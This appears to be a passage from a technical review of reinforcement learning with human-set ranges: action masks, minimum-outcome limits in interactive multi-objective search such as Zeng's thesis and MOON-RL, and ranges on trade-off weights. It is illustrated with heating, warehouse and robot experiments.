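Resampling explores evenly at first but can later override what the agent has learned. Suppose the best allowed setting is exactly 21 °C and the agent has learned to propose values close to it, half of them slightly too high. Resampling replaces that half with random values, so the house is at a random setting half the time. Clipping would work well here because it lowers every high proposal to 21 °C.

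With clipping or resampling, the designer must also decide which action to record. If the agent proposes 24 °C but the thermostat uses 21 °C, and the program records the resulting reward under 24 °C, the agent has no reason to stop proposing 24 °C. On a simulated drone, Krasowski and colleagues tested several ways of recording actions, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. Both clipping and resampling worked best when the program recorded the proposed action and added a penalty whenever the filter changed it.

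In the same study, resampling earned more reward on average than clipping or rescaling. But in *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024), three kinds of mask did better than resampling in a task where the agent had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Average returns were between −20 and 19 with the masks, −60 with resampling and −71 without a mask. In a three-dimensional drone task, resampling and the masks scored about the same. On average, the allowed actions made up 70% of all possible actions in the obstacle task and 25% in the drone task. Stolz and colleagues suggest that masks do better than resampling when the allowed share is not too small.

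Stolz and colleagues' masks also handle limits that link several actions. If two heaters share a 3 kW circuit, capping each at 1.5 kW is safe but rules out using 2.5 kW in a cold room and 0.5 kW in a warm one. Their "ray mask" draws a line from the centre of the allowed region through the agent's proposed action, then shortens the action's distance from the centre in proportion, so that the result always lies inside the region. For a single interval centred in the full range, this is the same as rescaling. Another method removes the part of the policy's probability distribution that lies outside the region and keeps the distribution's shape inside. With six linked actions, training with that method took about 170 times as long as training without a mask.

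### The best policy inside the range

A mask that is fixed, or depends only on the current state, creates a smaller problem with the same rewards and fewer actions. The learning rule doesn't use the removed actions, so an algorithm that finds the best policy in any problem of this kind will find the restricted optimum, which is the best policy in the smaller problem.

*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) models a forbidden action as one that earns nothing and sends the agent to a state it can never leave, where it earns nothing more. All other rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a forbidden action is never better than an allowed one. The paper concludes that if the agent knows the mask, learning the rest of the problem is statistically the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. Zabounidis and colleagues credit Keane and colleagues with a 2025 proof that masked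 value-based learning converges if each round of updates shrinks the remaining error.

If J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, the cost of the range is:

gap = (highest J(π) among all policies) − (highest J(π) among policies that stay inside the range)

The gap can't be negative, because every policy inside the range is also available to an unrestricted agent. It is zero if at least one of the best policies is inside the range, and positive otherwise. More training inside the range does not reduce the gap.

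An agent that has to discover the limits by trying actions loses additional reward. Reboul and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any learner that continues long enough loses at least H(d − 1)/4 in total reward, where H is the number of steps in an episode and d is the number of quantities needed to describe the mask. If an episode is a day of 24 steps and d is ten, the loss is at least 54, while a perfect day is worth at most 24. The agent avoids this loss if a person states the range in advance.

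In practice, few agents are certain to reach even the restricted optimum. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* that agents using neural networks have no general guarantee of finding the best policy. An experiment therefore compares two trained policies, and the difference in their performance depends both on the gap between the restricted and unrestricted optima and on how well each agent learned.

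### When the heating range pays off

The heating agent, with its ten hourly settings, shows how the gap and the reward lost during learning combine. Suppose the average reward is 0.5 at 19 °C, 0.6 at 20 °C, 0.55 at 21 °C, 0.8 at 22 °C and 0.2 at each of the other six settings. An agent tries every setting available to it 20 times and then keeps the one with the highest average. For simplicity, assume 20 tries per setting are enough to identify the best one.

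The unrestricted baseline spends 200 hours on its trials and earns 20 × (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.55 + 0.8 + 6 × 0.2) = 73. It then earns 0.8 an hour at 22 °C. After T hours, its total is 73 + 0.8(T − 200), or 0.8T − 87. The agent restricted to 19 to 21 °C finishes its trials in 60 hours and earns 20 × (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.55) = 33. It then earns 0.6 an hour at 20 °C, so its total is 33 + 0.6(T − 60), or 0.6T − 3.

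| Time since the start | Unrestricted total | Restricted total | Lead of the restricted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 73 | 117 | 44 |
| 336 hours (2 weeks) | 181.8 | 198.6 | 16.8 |
| 420 hours (17.5 days) | 249 | 249 | 0 |
| 4,320 hours (180 days) | 3,369 | 2,589 | −780 |

The restricted agent leads until hour 420, then falls behind by another 0.2 each hour. If 22 °C were also worth only 0.2, both agents would settle on 20 °C. The unrestricted agent's total would then be 0.6T − 59, and the restricted agent would keep a lead of 56 permanently.

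The break-even time is the difference between the two agents' losses during learning divided by the hourly gap, here (87 − 3)/0.2 = 420 hours. A smaller gap makes it longer. If 22 °C were worth 0.65, the unrestricted agent would need 1,140 hours, or about seven weeks, to catch up. A rough range is therefore helpful in a two-week holiday let, even though it excludes the best setting. In a house where the agent will run for years, even a small gap eventually outweighs any early advantage.

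The number of actions also matters. If the controller offered 90 more options, each worth 0.2, the unrestricted agent would have to try them all and would not catch up until hour 5,820, after about eight months. If the controller offered only 19, 20, 21 and 22 °C, the unrestricted agent would be ahead by 49 to 45 by the time it finished its 80 trials.

An unrestricted agent that explored more carefully would also catch up sooner. If it dropped each of the six poor settings after five tries instead of 20, it would catch up after 150 hours, or just over six days. A range therefore saves the most time for an agent that explores crudely.

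### Gains and losses in experiments

Stappert and colleagues tested a mask very similar to a preference interval. Their agent ran a simulated warehouse and chose how many items to order each period, in multiples of ten from 0 to 100. A standard formula, rather than a manager, suggested an order size, and the mask allowed only sizes within ten of it, which left at most three of the eleven options. They trained each agent for a million steps and measured the average cost per period, including storage and lost sales.

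| Cost of a lost sale, relative to storing an item for one period | Delivery time | Average cost without a mask | Average cost with the interval mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Fixed | 2.112 | 2.186 |
| Equal | Variable | 3.266 | 3.560 |
| Four times as high | Fixed | 5.330 | 5.058 |
| Four times as high | Variable | 8.311 | 7.933 |

The rule approaches the best possible policy as lost sales become very expensive. When lost sales were cheap, the mask raised costs by 4 to 9%, which Stappert and colleagues attribute to the rule being a poor guide in that case. When they were more expensive, the mask lowered costs by about 5%. Since a mask cannot improve the best available policy, the unrestricted agent must have failed to find its best policy, even after a million steps.

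Another of their tests shows that exploration can be hard even when an agent has few actions. The agent could switch off a building's air conditioning for 15 minutes at a time, at most three times a day, and had to keep electricity use below a limit of 1.24 units. It had only two actions, on and off, but there are 142,880 ways to place three switch-offs among the day's 96 periods. It also didn't learn whether it had succeeded until the end of the day. An agent choosing at random would use up its three switch-offs in about an hour and a half, usually long before the peak.

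Without a mask, the agent never succeeded in 100 test days. When the mask allowed a switch-off only if forecast use was at least 0.8, the agent succeeded on 56% of days with perfect forecasts. Raising the threshold to 1.0 increased success to 100%, but a threshold of 0.6 or lower was no better than having no mask. A range can therefore be too wide to help, as well as too narrow. The useful thresholds here were fairly close to the limit of 1.24, so whoever set them already knew much of the answer.

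Stolz and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker with a cap on the combined power of its joints, which allowed about 8% of the possible actions. With the ray mask, the agent reached an average return of 1,942. The same algorithm without the cap reached 2,178, and only 0.05% of its actions would have met the cap. The cap seems to have reduced the return by about 11%, although the returns varied so widely (standard deviations of about 1,000 and 1,200) that the true difference could be much larger or close to zero. When Stolz and colleagues kept the cap but ended the attempt whenever the agent exceeded it, instead of using a mask, the agent learned almost nothing and scored 1.2.

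If the range is only a rough guess, the designer can phase it out during training. In *CAMEL*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a simple control program for each of three simulated robots. They let the learning agent choose only actions within 0.3 of the program's suggestion, on a scale from −1 to 1. The limits applied at every step at first, then less and less often, and disappeared after a fifth of the training. On a four-legged robot, the agent learned nearly as well as it did with suggestions from an expert policy. On a two-legged walker, the language model's program was poor, and the agent did about as well as it did without limits.

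Zhao and colleagues also tested limits based on random suggestions. An agent that stayed within these limits throughout training, and did not receive them as an input, failed to learn. An agent whose limits loosened over time finished close to the unrestricted baseline. But a fixed timetable loosens a good range as quickly as a bad one. Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning, which chooses among several candidate ranges, and methods that treat the range as a prior belief instead use the agent's experience to decide how closely to follow a range.

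### Pointing at objects in Sophie's Kitchen

The masks in these experiments came from rules and programs. A 2006 experiment gives some evidence that people want to narrow an agent's choices while it learns, even when nobody asks them to. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to train Sophie, a robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The game had about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each, and Sophie used Q-learning.

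The players could not choose Sophie's actions. They used the mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to show that a reward was about that object. The instructions described these messages as feedback. The learning algorithm ignored which object a player had clicked and treated every reward as feedback on the whole situation, so clicking did not narrow the actions Sophie could try. Players trained Sophie for as long as they liked and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could then bake alone. All but one taught Sophie the task.

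Many players used the object clicks to suggest what Sophie should do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it was still on the shelf, although Sophie had done nothing with it that deserved a reward. Eight players gave fewer than half of their object rewards for the object Sophie had used last. Many stopped using object rewards over time, and some said in interviews that the rewards didn't seem to work.

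The players also used rewards in ways that the algorithm was not designed for. On average, 69.8% of their rewards were positive, and most players favoured positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage Sophie, or may have stopped sending negative rewards because Sophie did not visibly react to them. An algorithm that treats every reward as a judgement of the last action will misinterpret both encouragement and suggestions.

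For the next version of the game, the researchers added a separate control for guidance. A player could right-click on an object just before Sophie acted, and the algorithm would try to choose an action involving that object. When several actions seemed equally good, Sophie looked back and forth between objects to show players that help would be useful. After a negative reward, Sophie undid the last action where possible. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, Breazeal and colleagues, 2006) describes follow-up studies with 200 people playing modified versions of the game, along with work on a physical robot called Leonardo. The researchers concluded that human guidance during exploration can improve learning. Each right-click affected only Sophie's next action, so a bad suggestion could waste a step but could not permanently exclude an object, as a fixed range can.

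## Limiting the search to outcomes at least as good as a chosen one

A person may recognise a good result even if they cannot say which actions an agent should take. Few drivers could list the right pedal positions for a trip, but most could choose between two trips by comparing their times and fuel bills. Interactive multi-objective learning collects choices like this while the agent is still training. The program shows the person the objective vectors of some policies it has found and uses their response to decide what to try next.

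Asking people for their preferences only after training would also let them see what is achievable before they answer, but by then the program has spent time on every kind of trade-off. They must then sort through many policies irrelevant to what they want, as Li and Guo (2024) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

### Steering towards a target point

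Mannor and Shimkin describe an early form of the idea in *The Steering Approach for Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent receives a separate reward for each goal and tries to bring its long-run average rewards into a target set. For a heating agent, the set could be a range for each goal, such as 5 to 7 for both comfort and economy.

An agent can bring its average scores into such a set by switching between policies, even if no single policy's scores fall inside it. Suppose one heating policy scores 9 for comfort and 3 for economy, and another scores 3 and 9. Using each half the time gives an average of 6 on both goals. A steering agent tracks its averages and corrects them. If comfort has averaged 7 and economy 5, it uses the economical policy until the two averages are equal.

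*Steering Approaches to Pareto-Optimal Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues, 2017) presents Q-steering, in which a person sees a picture of the Pareto front and can move a target point while the agent learns. The agent tries to reduce the distance between its average rewards and that point. The paper also applies Q-steering to a battery in a home solar power system. *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025) says that a Q-steering agent can fail to reach the best policy when the user strongly favours one goal, and that the method needs a lot of memory, which makes it hard to use on larger problems.

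Measuring distance to the person's chosen point also penalizes a policy for exceeding it. If the chosen point is 6 on both goals, a policy scoring 8 and 6 is as far away as one scoring 4 and 6. Treating the point as a minimum avoids this.

*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) defines an ideal procedure of this kind, called a Pareto oracle. Given a point r, it returns a policy that scores above r on every goal and that no other policy beats on every goal at once. If no policy scores above r, the oracle reports that, so the person knows the minimum is too demanding. An agent in training usually cannot show that no such policy exists, because there may be one it has not found yet.

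### How Zeng's method works

Zeng's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology applies a minimum of this kind during training. It combines two existing methods. PGMORL trains a population of policies to cover the whole Pareto front. E-NAUTILUS helps a person choose from a front that already exists. The person starts from a poor outcome and repeatedly picks from a few points, each better on every goal than the last pick, until they reach the front. Zeng moved this narrowing into the training itself:

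1. The program creates six agents, gives each a different set of trade-off weights and trains them for a fixed warm-up period. It asks the user nothing yet, because the agents' early behaviour is too noisy to judge.
2. The program tests the policies and shows the user those that no other policy dominates. The user picks a favourite.
3. The program sets a lower limit on each goal, slightly below the favourite's score, and sets aside every policy that falls below either limit.
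4. A prediction model uses past results to select which of the remaining policies to train further, and with which weights. The program trains six of these combinations.
5. The program returns to the second step, and each such round is one generation. When training ends, the user picks a final policy from those within the limits.

Li and Guo found in preliminary experiments that asking for preferences at the very start was ineffective, which supports the warm-up. The first policies were so far from the Pareto front that they could mislead the person.

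The lower limit for each goal is

ℓ(z) = z − δ√|z|

where z is the favourite's score on that goal and δ is a small number that controls the slack. Suppose a car's policies have penalties for time and fuel, so that scores closer to zero are better, and the user's favourite scores −1.8 for time and −0.5 for fuel. With an illustrative δ of 0.1, the limit is −1.8 − 0.1 × 1.34 = −1.93 for time and −0.5 − 0.1 × 0.71 = −0.57 for fuel. A policy scoring −1.9 and −0.4 can still receive training. A policy scoring −1.0 and −0.6 cannot, although it is much faster and uses only a little more fuel than the favourite.

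Because of the square root, the slack depends on the units. In the example, it is about 7.5% of the time score. If the designer multiplied all time scores by 100, the favourite would score −180 and the slack would be 1.34, or about 0.75%. The range would be ten times tighter even though the user wants the same thing. The thesis does not give the δ used in its experiments, so it is hard to tell how tight the limits were.

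These limits form a range with no upper end, which the user sets by choosing a policy instead of entering numbers. They determine which policies receive more training, but they do not restrict what a policy does while it trains, so they would not keep a house warm during learning, for example. A newly trained policy can fall outside the limits. The program still tests it, and the user can choose it, which moves the limits. Otherwise the policy receives no more training, so the search cannot continue from it.

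### Tests on a car and a running robot

Zeng tested the method on two standard simulations. In mountain car, a car at the bottom of a valley has to reach a flag on a hill, with penalties for time and fuel. In HalfCheetah, a robot with nine body parts gets rewards for running forward and penalties for large joint movements.

Each test fixed a target score for each of the two goals and measured how many training steps the program needed to find a policy that dominated the target. A run failed if it reached the maximum of 5 million steps for mountain car or 7.5 million for HalfCheetah. In every generation, a simulated user picked the policy closest to the target, so no people took part. The baseline was PGMORL without the limits. Each version ran five times per target, with a different random seed each time.

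| Task and target scores | Average with limits (million steps) | Failed runs | Average without limits (million steps) | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, balanced (−1, −1) | 2.45 | 0 of 5 | 1.97 | 0 of 5 |
| Mountain car, time-focused (−0.8, −1.2) | 2.93 | 0 of 5 | no result | 5 of 5 |
| Mountain car, fuel-focused (−1.8, −0.5) | 1.58 | 0 of 5 | 3.10 | 2 of 5 |
| HalfCheetah, balanced (5, −7) | 3.85 | 2 of 5 | 1.69 | 0 of 5 |
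| HalfCheetah, speed-focused (7, −20) | 6.23 | 4 of 5 | 2.65 | 1 of 5 |
| HalfCheetah, low-effort (1, −0.5) | 3.07 | 0 of 5 | 6.54 | 4 of 5 |

The limits helped with three of the four lopsided targets. They hurt with both balanced targets and with the speed-focused robot.

Zeng does not explain how failed runs count toward the averages, but the HalfCheetah figures suggest that each counts as 7.5 million steps. With limits, only one run reached the speed-focused target, yet the thesis gives a standard deviation, which requires more than one run. Using 7.5 million steps for each failed run reproduces the reported standard deviations, assuming the thesis swapped those for the speed-focused and low-effort targets.

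If so, the averages reflect both how quickly successful runs finished and how many runs failed. For the speed-focused target, the only successful run with limits took about 5 × 6.23 − 4 × 7.5 = 1.15 million steps, compared with an average of 1.44 million for the baseline's four successes. For the balanced target, the three successful runs with limits averaged 1.41 million steps, and the baseline's five averaged 1.69 million. On these two targets, a restricted search either succeeded about as quickly as the baseline or got stuck. Zeng also observed that successful runs took a similar number of steps with and without limits.

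Five runs are too few to establish most of these differences. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p = 0.008 for the time-focused car, where the limits raised successes from zero to five out of five, and p = 0.048 for the low-effort robot. The speed-focused robot succeeded once with limits and four times without them, which gives only p = 0.21. Pooling that target with the balanced one gives 4 successes in 10 runs with limits and 9 in 10 without them, or p = 0.06. These counts are somewhat stronger evidence that the limits help than that they hurt.

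### How the limits can block a path

Zeng suggests that a balanced policy is easier to find when the search has no limits, because it can be reached from several directions. A policy might first learn to drive fast and then, with more weight on fuel, learn to drive economically, or it might learn these in the opposite order. Limits around a balanced chosen outcome rule out both routes, since each starts with a policy that is poor on one goal. The search can then improve only by getting better on both goals together. Limits help when the user cares mostly about one goal, because they prevent the search from wasting much of its training on policies at the other end of the front, as the baseline does.

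This account does not explain the result for the speed-focused robot, where the preference was lopsided but the limits still made the results worse. Zeng attributes this to HalfCheetah's need for thorough exploration. The restricted search settled on a mediocre policy, and the simulated user chose it again for several generations.

As a made-up example, suppose the target is 7 for speed and −20 for effort, and the program has found two policies. One scores 3 and −19, a slow run with moderate effort. The other scores 4 and −25, a faster but clumsy run that wastes energy. The simulated user picks the first because it is closer to the target. With δ at 0.1, the effort limit becomes −19.4, so the program stops training the second policy. With more training, that policy might have learned to run smoothly and reached 7 and −19, which meets the target and lies inside the limits, but the limits blocked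 the path to that result.

Zeng's second set of tests used different simulated users and shows the same trap developing over time. Each user gave fixed weights to the two goals and always picked the policy with the highest weighted score. There were three runs per user. On HalfCheetah, the user with equal weights got better policies with the limits during the first half of training, but the baseline then overtook the limited search. The baseline was clearly better for the user who favoured speed, and the two were about equal for the user who favoured low effort.

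The restricted search did better in mountain car. It performed similarly to the unrestricted search for most of the training and finished slightly ahead for all three users, though it started behind for the user who favoured fuel economy. Zeng suspects that an agent that learns to save fuel too early has trouble reaching the flag, so its attempts last longer and can use more fuel in total. It would therefore do better to learn to be quick first and economical afterwards.

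In one HalfCheetah run for the low-effort user, the limits removed every policy from the population, leaving none to train. Zeng thinks this probably happened because the program keeps only the best-performing policies from each generation, and in that run none of the survivors met the limits. The favourite always meets the limits set by its own score, so it must have dropped out of the population, perhaps because the user had picked it from an earlier generation or because it scored worse when the program tested it again. A program could avoid this by always keeping the current favourite.

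### Other explanations for the failures

In some of the failures, the limits may have excluded the optimum as well as blocked the path to it. The policy closest to a target can be better than the target on one goal. Suppose the target is 5 for speed and −7 for effort, and the favourite scores 5.5 and −8. With δ at 0.1, the lower limit on speed is 5.27, so a policy that meets the target with a speed of 5.1 lies outside the range. The program would still count that policy as a success if it appeared, but would not train any policy like it in the meantime. Zeng's results do not separate these two causes. An experimenter could separate them by fixing the limits at the target itself, which would keep every successful policy inside the range.

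PGMORL's prediction model may also contribute. *PA2D-MORL* (2026), which presents a competing method, suggests that the model tends to get stuck and cannot guide policies to better regions, citing PGMORL's much worse results on two other simulated robots, Humanoid and Walker2d. Both of Zeng's versions used the model, so it cannot explain the difference between them by itself, but it may do more damage when the limits leave it few policies to choose from. *PA2D-MORL* chooses policies to train partly at random and trains them in different directions, in part to keep them from all getting stuck in the same place.

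Preferences can guide a search on HalfCheetah without trapping it. Li and Guo's program asks the user to choose between two policies, learns from the answers and directs training towards policies like the preferred ones, without setting a minimum score. They compared it with PGMORL over ten runs, measuring how closely policies matched the user's wishes, with lower scores being better. When the first of the two goals mattered most on HalfCheetah, their best policy scored 7.541 and PGMORL's 7.554, while the averages over all the policies each method found were 7.542 and 8.584. Their program therefore did better mostly by avoiding irrelevant policies, and its best policy was no worse than PGMORL's. This suggests that the strict limits caused Zeng's failures, although the two studies used different versions of the robot, and Li and Guo did not test a balanced preference on it.

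Another way to avoid the trap is to let the user narrow the options only after training. Zeng compared the new method with E-NAUTILUS, in which the user chose from a front that PGMORL had already produced. On HalfCheetah, the policies chosen with E-NAUTILUS generally dominated the new method's for the user with equal weights, but the new method found better low-effort policies. On mountain car, neither method's final policies dominated the other's. The comparison combined only three runs of each method, and E-NAUTILUS offered three options in each of three rounds.

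### What the simulated users leave out

Zeng's simulated users never changed their minds. As Zeng notes, a real person who saw the same policy in several generations might pick a different one, which would move the limits and could free the search. The tests may therefore exaggerate the danger of getting stuck. But people tire, and a tired user who kept choosing the same policy would behave like the simulated one. The method asks for a choice in every generation, and the average run in the threshold tests took between 11 and 85 minutes, depending on the task and target. Zeng did not study fatigue.

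The weighted scores in the second set of tests also depend on the units. On mountain car, the final policies clustered around good times, apparently because time had the larger scale, and they spread out more when Zeng rescaled the rewards. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (Felten, Talbi and Danoy, 2023) reports a similar bias in a task that set speed against energy use, where most of the best policies lay at the fast end. With equal weights on HalfCheetah, Zeng's low-effort target would score 0.25 and the balanced target −1, so a user with "balanced" weights would prefer the low-effort target. "Balanced" therefore means different things in the two sets of tests.

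Both tasks had only two goals, because the version of PGMORL that Zeng built on supports no more. Strict limits would probably rule out more policies if there were more goals, since a policy has to meet every limit. If a policy had an independent 50% chance of meeting each limit, a quarter of policies would qualify with two goals and about 3% with five.

Zeng proposes relaxing the limits when progress stalls, but did not test this.

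### Searching along a direction with MOON-RL

*MOON-RL* (Artomov, Massoudi and Schiffmann, 2026) steers the search towards a preferred outcome without setting a minimum. It uses reinforcement learning to design actuators, each made of an electric motor and a gearbox, which must satisfy strict technical constraints while balancing goals such as cost and safety. The user names a target outcome, which need not be achievable. The program uses the target only to draw a line towards it from the current design's scores.

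The agent then makes small changes to the design and sees how the scores move. Before any penalty for breaking a constraint, its reward is

p × e^(−d²)

where p is the progress along the line and d is the distance from it. If p is 2, the reward is 2 on the line, 0.74 at a distance of 1 and 0.04 at a distance of 2. Designs far from the line earn almost nothing, but the program does not discard them. If a design satisfies the constraints and no other design dominates it, it enters an archive.

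At regular intervals, the program resets the agent and restarts from a design in the archive. It picks the design at random, favoring those closer to the target, and draws a new line from there. This way the search can return to the target from a different side, which Zeng's limits often prevent. When Artomov and colleagues removed the restarts, the search got stuck more often. On one actuator problem, restarting at least once every 8,000 evaluated designs was enough, and restarting much less often clearly made the results worse.

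They compared MOON-RL with several evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of designs by selection and variation. One of these, NSGA-II, searches for the whole Pareto front, and R-NSGA-II is a version that favours designs near a target. LCMEA is a newer algorithm for large problems with many constraints. They ran each method 30 times on each problem, with 300,000 evaluations per run. The main measure was hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that the designs dominate, counted only near the line to the target. The table shows how many runs reached 75% of the best known value, with the median number of evaluations needed in brackets.

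| Problem | MOON-RL | LCMEA | NSGA-II (whole front) | R-NSGA-II (near a target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator CS1 | 30 (16,440) | 27 (30,800) | 13 (159,800) | 7 (14,400) |
| Actuator CT1 | 30 (5,120) | 30 (5,500) | 30 (5,200) | 30 (4,000) |
| Actuator CTS1 | 30 (8,400) | 30 (12,800) | 30 (5,800) | 30 (4,600) |
| Artificial problem DAS-CMOP3-11 | 24 (28,360) | 30 (8,500) | 27 (22,400) | 9 (50,600) |

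MOON-RL did best on CS1, where it was the only method in the full comparison to reach this level in every run, though LCMEA achieved a slightly higher final hypervolume there (54.6 against MOON-RL's 52.0). On the other two actuator problems, MOON-RL was reliable but not the fastest. Six of its runs failed on the artificial problem, whose Pareto front is designed to be hard to approach.

The two versions of NSGA-II provide further evidence about focusing a search, from many more runs than Zeng's. On CT1 and CTS1, favouring designs near the target saved about a fifth of the evaluations. On CS1, it made successful runs about eleven times faster but reduced their number from 13 to 7. On the artificial problem, the number of successful runs fell from 27 to 9. In a similar pair of algorithms, NSGA-III had 30 successes and its target-focused version had 1. A blocked path would produce such drops,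 although these algorithms learn no policy and favour nearby designs instead of enforcing a minimum.

MOON-RL's results do not depend entirely on reinforcement learning. Artomov and colleagues replaced the agent with CMA-ES, a standard optimisation method, and kept the direction and the restarts. CMA-ES did slightly better on CS1, better on CTS1 and about equally well on CT1. The learning agent did clearly better only on the artificial problem.

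The method also produces a finished design, whereas Zeng's produces a policy that an agent can keep using. Artomov and colleagues' search needs a starting design that meets all the constraints, and on CS1 the program drew about 450 random designs on average to find one. The tests covered only two or three goals, and the target stayed fixed throughout each run. A short film shows a user moving the target during a run, but Artomov and colleagues have not yet measured how quickly the search adapts or how well people steer it.

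## Ranges on how much each goal counts

A range on trade-off weights lets a gain on one goal make up for a loss on another, and limits only the rate of exchange. A minimum score instead rules out any policy that does badly on one goal, however well it does on the others. A householder may not know exactly how much comfort matters but still be sure that it matters between 1.5 and 4 times as much as saving energy. If the two weights add up to 1, the weight on comfort is between 0.6 and 0.8.

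### Which policies are worth learning

Suppose a heating agent could learn three policies, which score A = (10, 2), B = (7, 6) and C = (2, 9) for comfort and energy savings. None of them dominates another. If w is the weight on comfort, their weighted scores are:

- A: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w
- B: 7w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + w
- C: 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

A beats B when w is above 4/7, or about 0.57, and B beats C when w is above 3/8. With a range of 0.6 to 0.8, A is always best, so the agent does not need to learn B or C. With a range of 0.4 to 0.8, either A or B can be best, so the agent needs to learn only those two.

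A slightly wrong range may lower the score only a little. If the householder gives 0.6 to 0.8 but the true weight is 0.5, A scores 6 and B would have scored 6.5. The loss is larger if the true weight is 0.2, because A scores 3.6 and C would have scored 7.6.

The program starts without A, B and C, so it has to find the policies that are best somewhere in the range. *Evolving Robust Policy Coverage Sets in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Abdelfattah, Kasmarik and Hu, 2018) describes an earlier algorithm, optimistic linear support, which trains a policy at each of two extreme weights and then tries weights in between. Suppose the program always tries the weight at which two neighbouring policies tie, and each training run finds the best policy for its weight. Without a range, it finds C at w = 0 and A at w = 1. These tie at 7/15, where the third run finds B. Two more runs, at 3/8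 and 4/7, find nothing better, making five in total. With a range of 0.4 to 0.8, the program needs three runs, at 0.4, 4/7 and 0.8. With 0.6 to 0.8, it needs only two, because A is best at both ends, and a policy that is best at both ends is also best everywhere between them.

Ranges on three or more goals need a further check, because the weights must still add up to 1. For example, the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4 are each 0.2 wide, but they allow only the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, because the lower ends already add up to 1.

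### Policies that no weight can find

A fourth policy, D = (5, 7), is on the Pareto front because none of the other three dominates it. Its weighted score is 7 − 2w, which is higher than B's only when w is below 1/3 and higher than C's only when w is above 0.4. D is therefore never the best policy, whatever range the householder gives.

This is because D lies on a concave part of the front between B and C. Using B three days in five and C on the other two gives an average of (5, 7.2), which is better than D. The mixture's weighted score is an average of the scores of B and C, so at least one of them must score as high as the mixture, and therefore higher than D.

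If only long-run averages matter, the householder loses nothing by using the mixture. But only D would satisfy someone who wants at least 5 for comfort and 7 for savings every day. Setting a minimum for each outcome would select D, as would some other ways of combining the scores, such as the Chebyshev method. This method measures how far a policy falls short of the best known score on each goal, multiplies each shortfall by its weight and uses the larger result as the policy's score, with lower scores being better. The best known scores are 10 for comfort and 9 for savings, so D falls short by 5 and 2. With w at 0.3, D's larger weighted shortfall is 1.5, compared with 2.1 for B, 2.4 for C and 4.9 for A. D is the best policy by this method for any w between 0.2 and 0.375.

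Weighted sums also make the result change abruptly. As w passes 4/7, the best policy changes from B to A, and comfort jumps from 7 to 10. In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) studied nonlinear scoring rules and proved that, under mild conditions, each preference leads to exactly one set of scores on the front, and a small change in the preference can change those scores only slightly. A person adjusting a range would find such a system easier to predict.

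### Training only inside the range

The simplest way to use a range during learning is to draw a new weight from it for each training episode. If the program draws evenly from 0 to 1, policy C is best for 37.5% of the episodes and B for about 20%. If it draws evenly from 0.4 to 0.8, C is never best and B is best for 43% of the episodes.

Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, calculated what an agent needs if it explores without any information about the weights and must later serve whatever weights a customer names. The number of episodes that guarantees a nearly optimal policy grows in proportion to

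min(d, S) × H³SA/ε²

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of goals, S the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and ε the shortfall the customer will tolerate. Going from two goals to six triples this number if there are at least six states. When the weights are known and fixed, the problem is no harder than learning with a single goal. A range falls between these two cases. The result is a worst-case calculation in which an imagined adversary picks the weights, so it does not show how much a real person's range would save.

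Like Zeng's limits on outcomes, a weight range does not restrict what the agent does while it trains. It can also rule out a useful order of learning. If a car does better when it learns speed before fuel economy, as Zeng suspected in mountain car, a range that always puts most of the weight on fuel would remove that first stage.

Designers who want to keep several policies ready can also divide the weights into regions. Abdelfattah and colleagues did this in 2018 with a method they called fuzzy policy bootstrapping. They assumed that a small number of "steppingstone" policies could each serve as a starting point for an interval of preferences, so the agent would not need a separate policy for every weight. In a fuzzy division, neighbouring regions overlap, and a weight near a border belongs partly to both. A second part of the program, rather than a person, generated the preferences and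 received an internal reward for choosing weights where the agent's performance was uncertain. It could also return to earlier regions when the environment changed. Such a program could use a range from a person to select which regions to maintain.

### One policy for every weight

A more common method now is to train a single neural network that takes the weights as an input, along with the state. At the end of training, a user can change the weights and get different behaviour without retraining. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, describe the usual procedure:

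1. The program draws a set of weights at the start of an episode and gives it to the policy.
2. The agent acts, and a second network estimates its future reward on each goal separately.
3. The program works out how much better or worse each action was than expected on each goal, then combines these differences using the episode's weights.
4. It updates the policy to make actions with a high combined result more likely.

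A designer with a range would change only the first step.

Sharing one network across weights reduces training because neighbouring weights often call for similar behaviour. *PCHC* (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk and to get up after a fall, and reports that one shared policy was as effective as policies trained separately at fixed weights. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, trained one policy for a heavy-duty hybrid powertrain with six costs. The battery also had to finish each trip with its charge inside a set band. In a representative training run, the policy met that requirement for all 32 combinations of weights they tested, on six driving cycles. Both studies drew the training weights at random.

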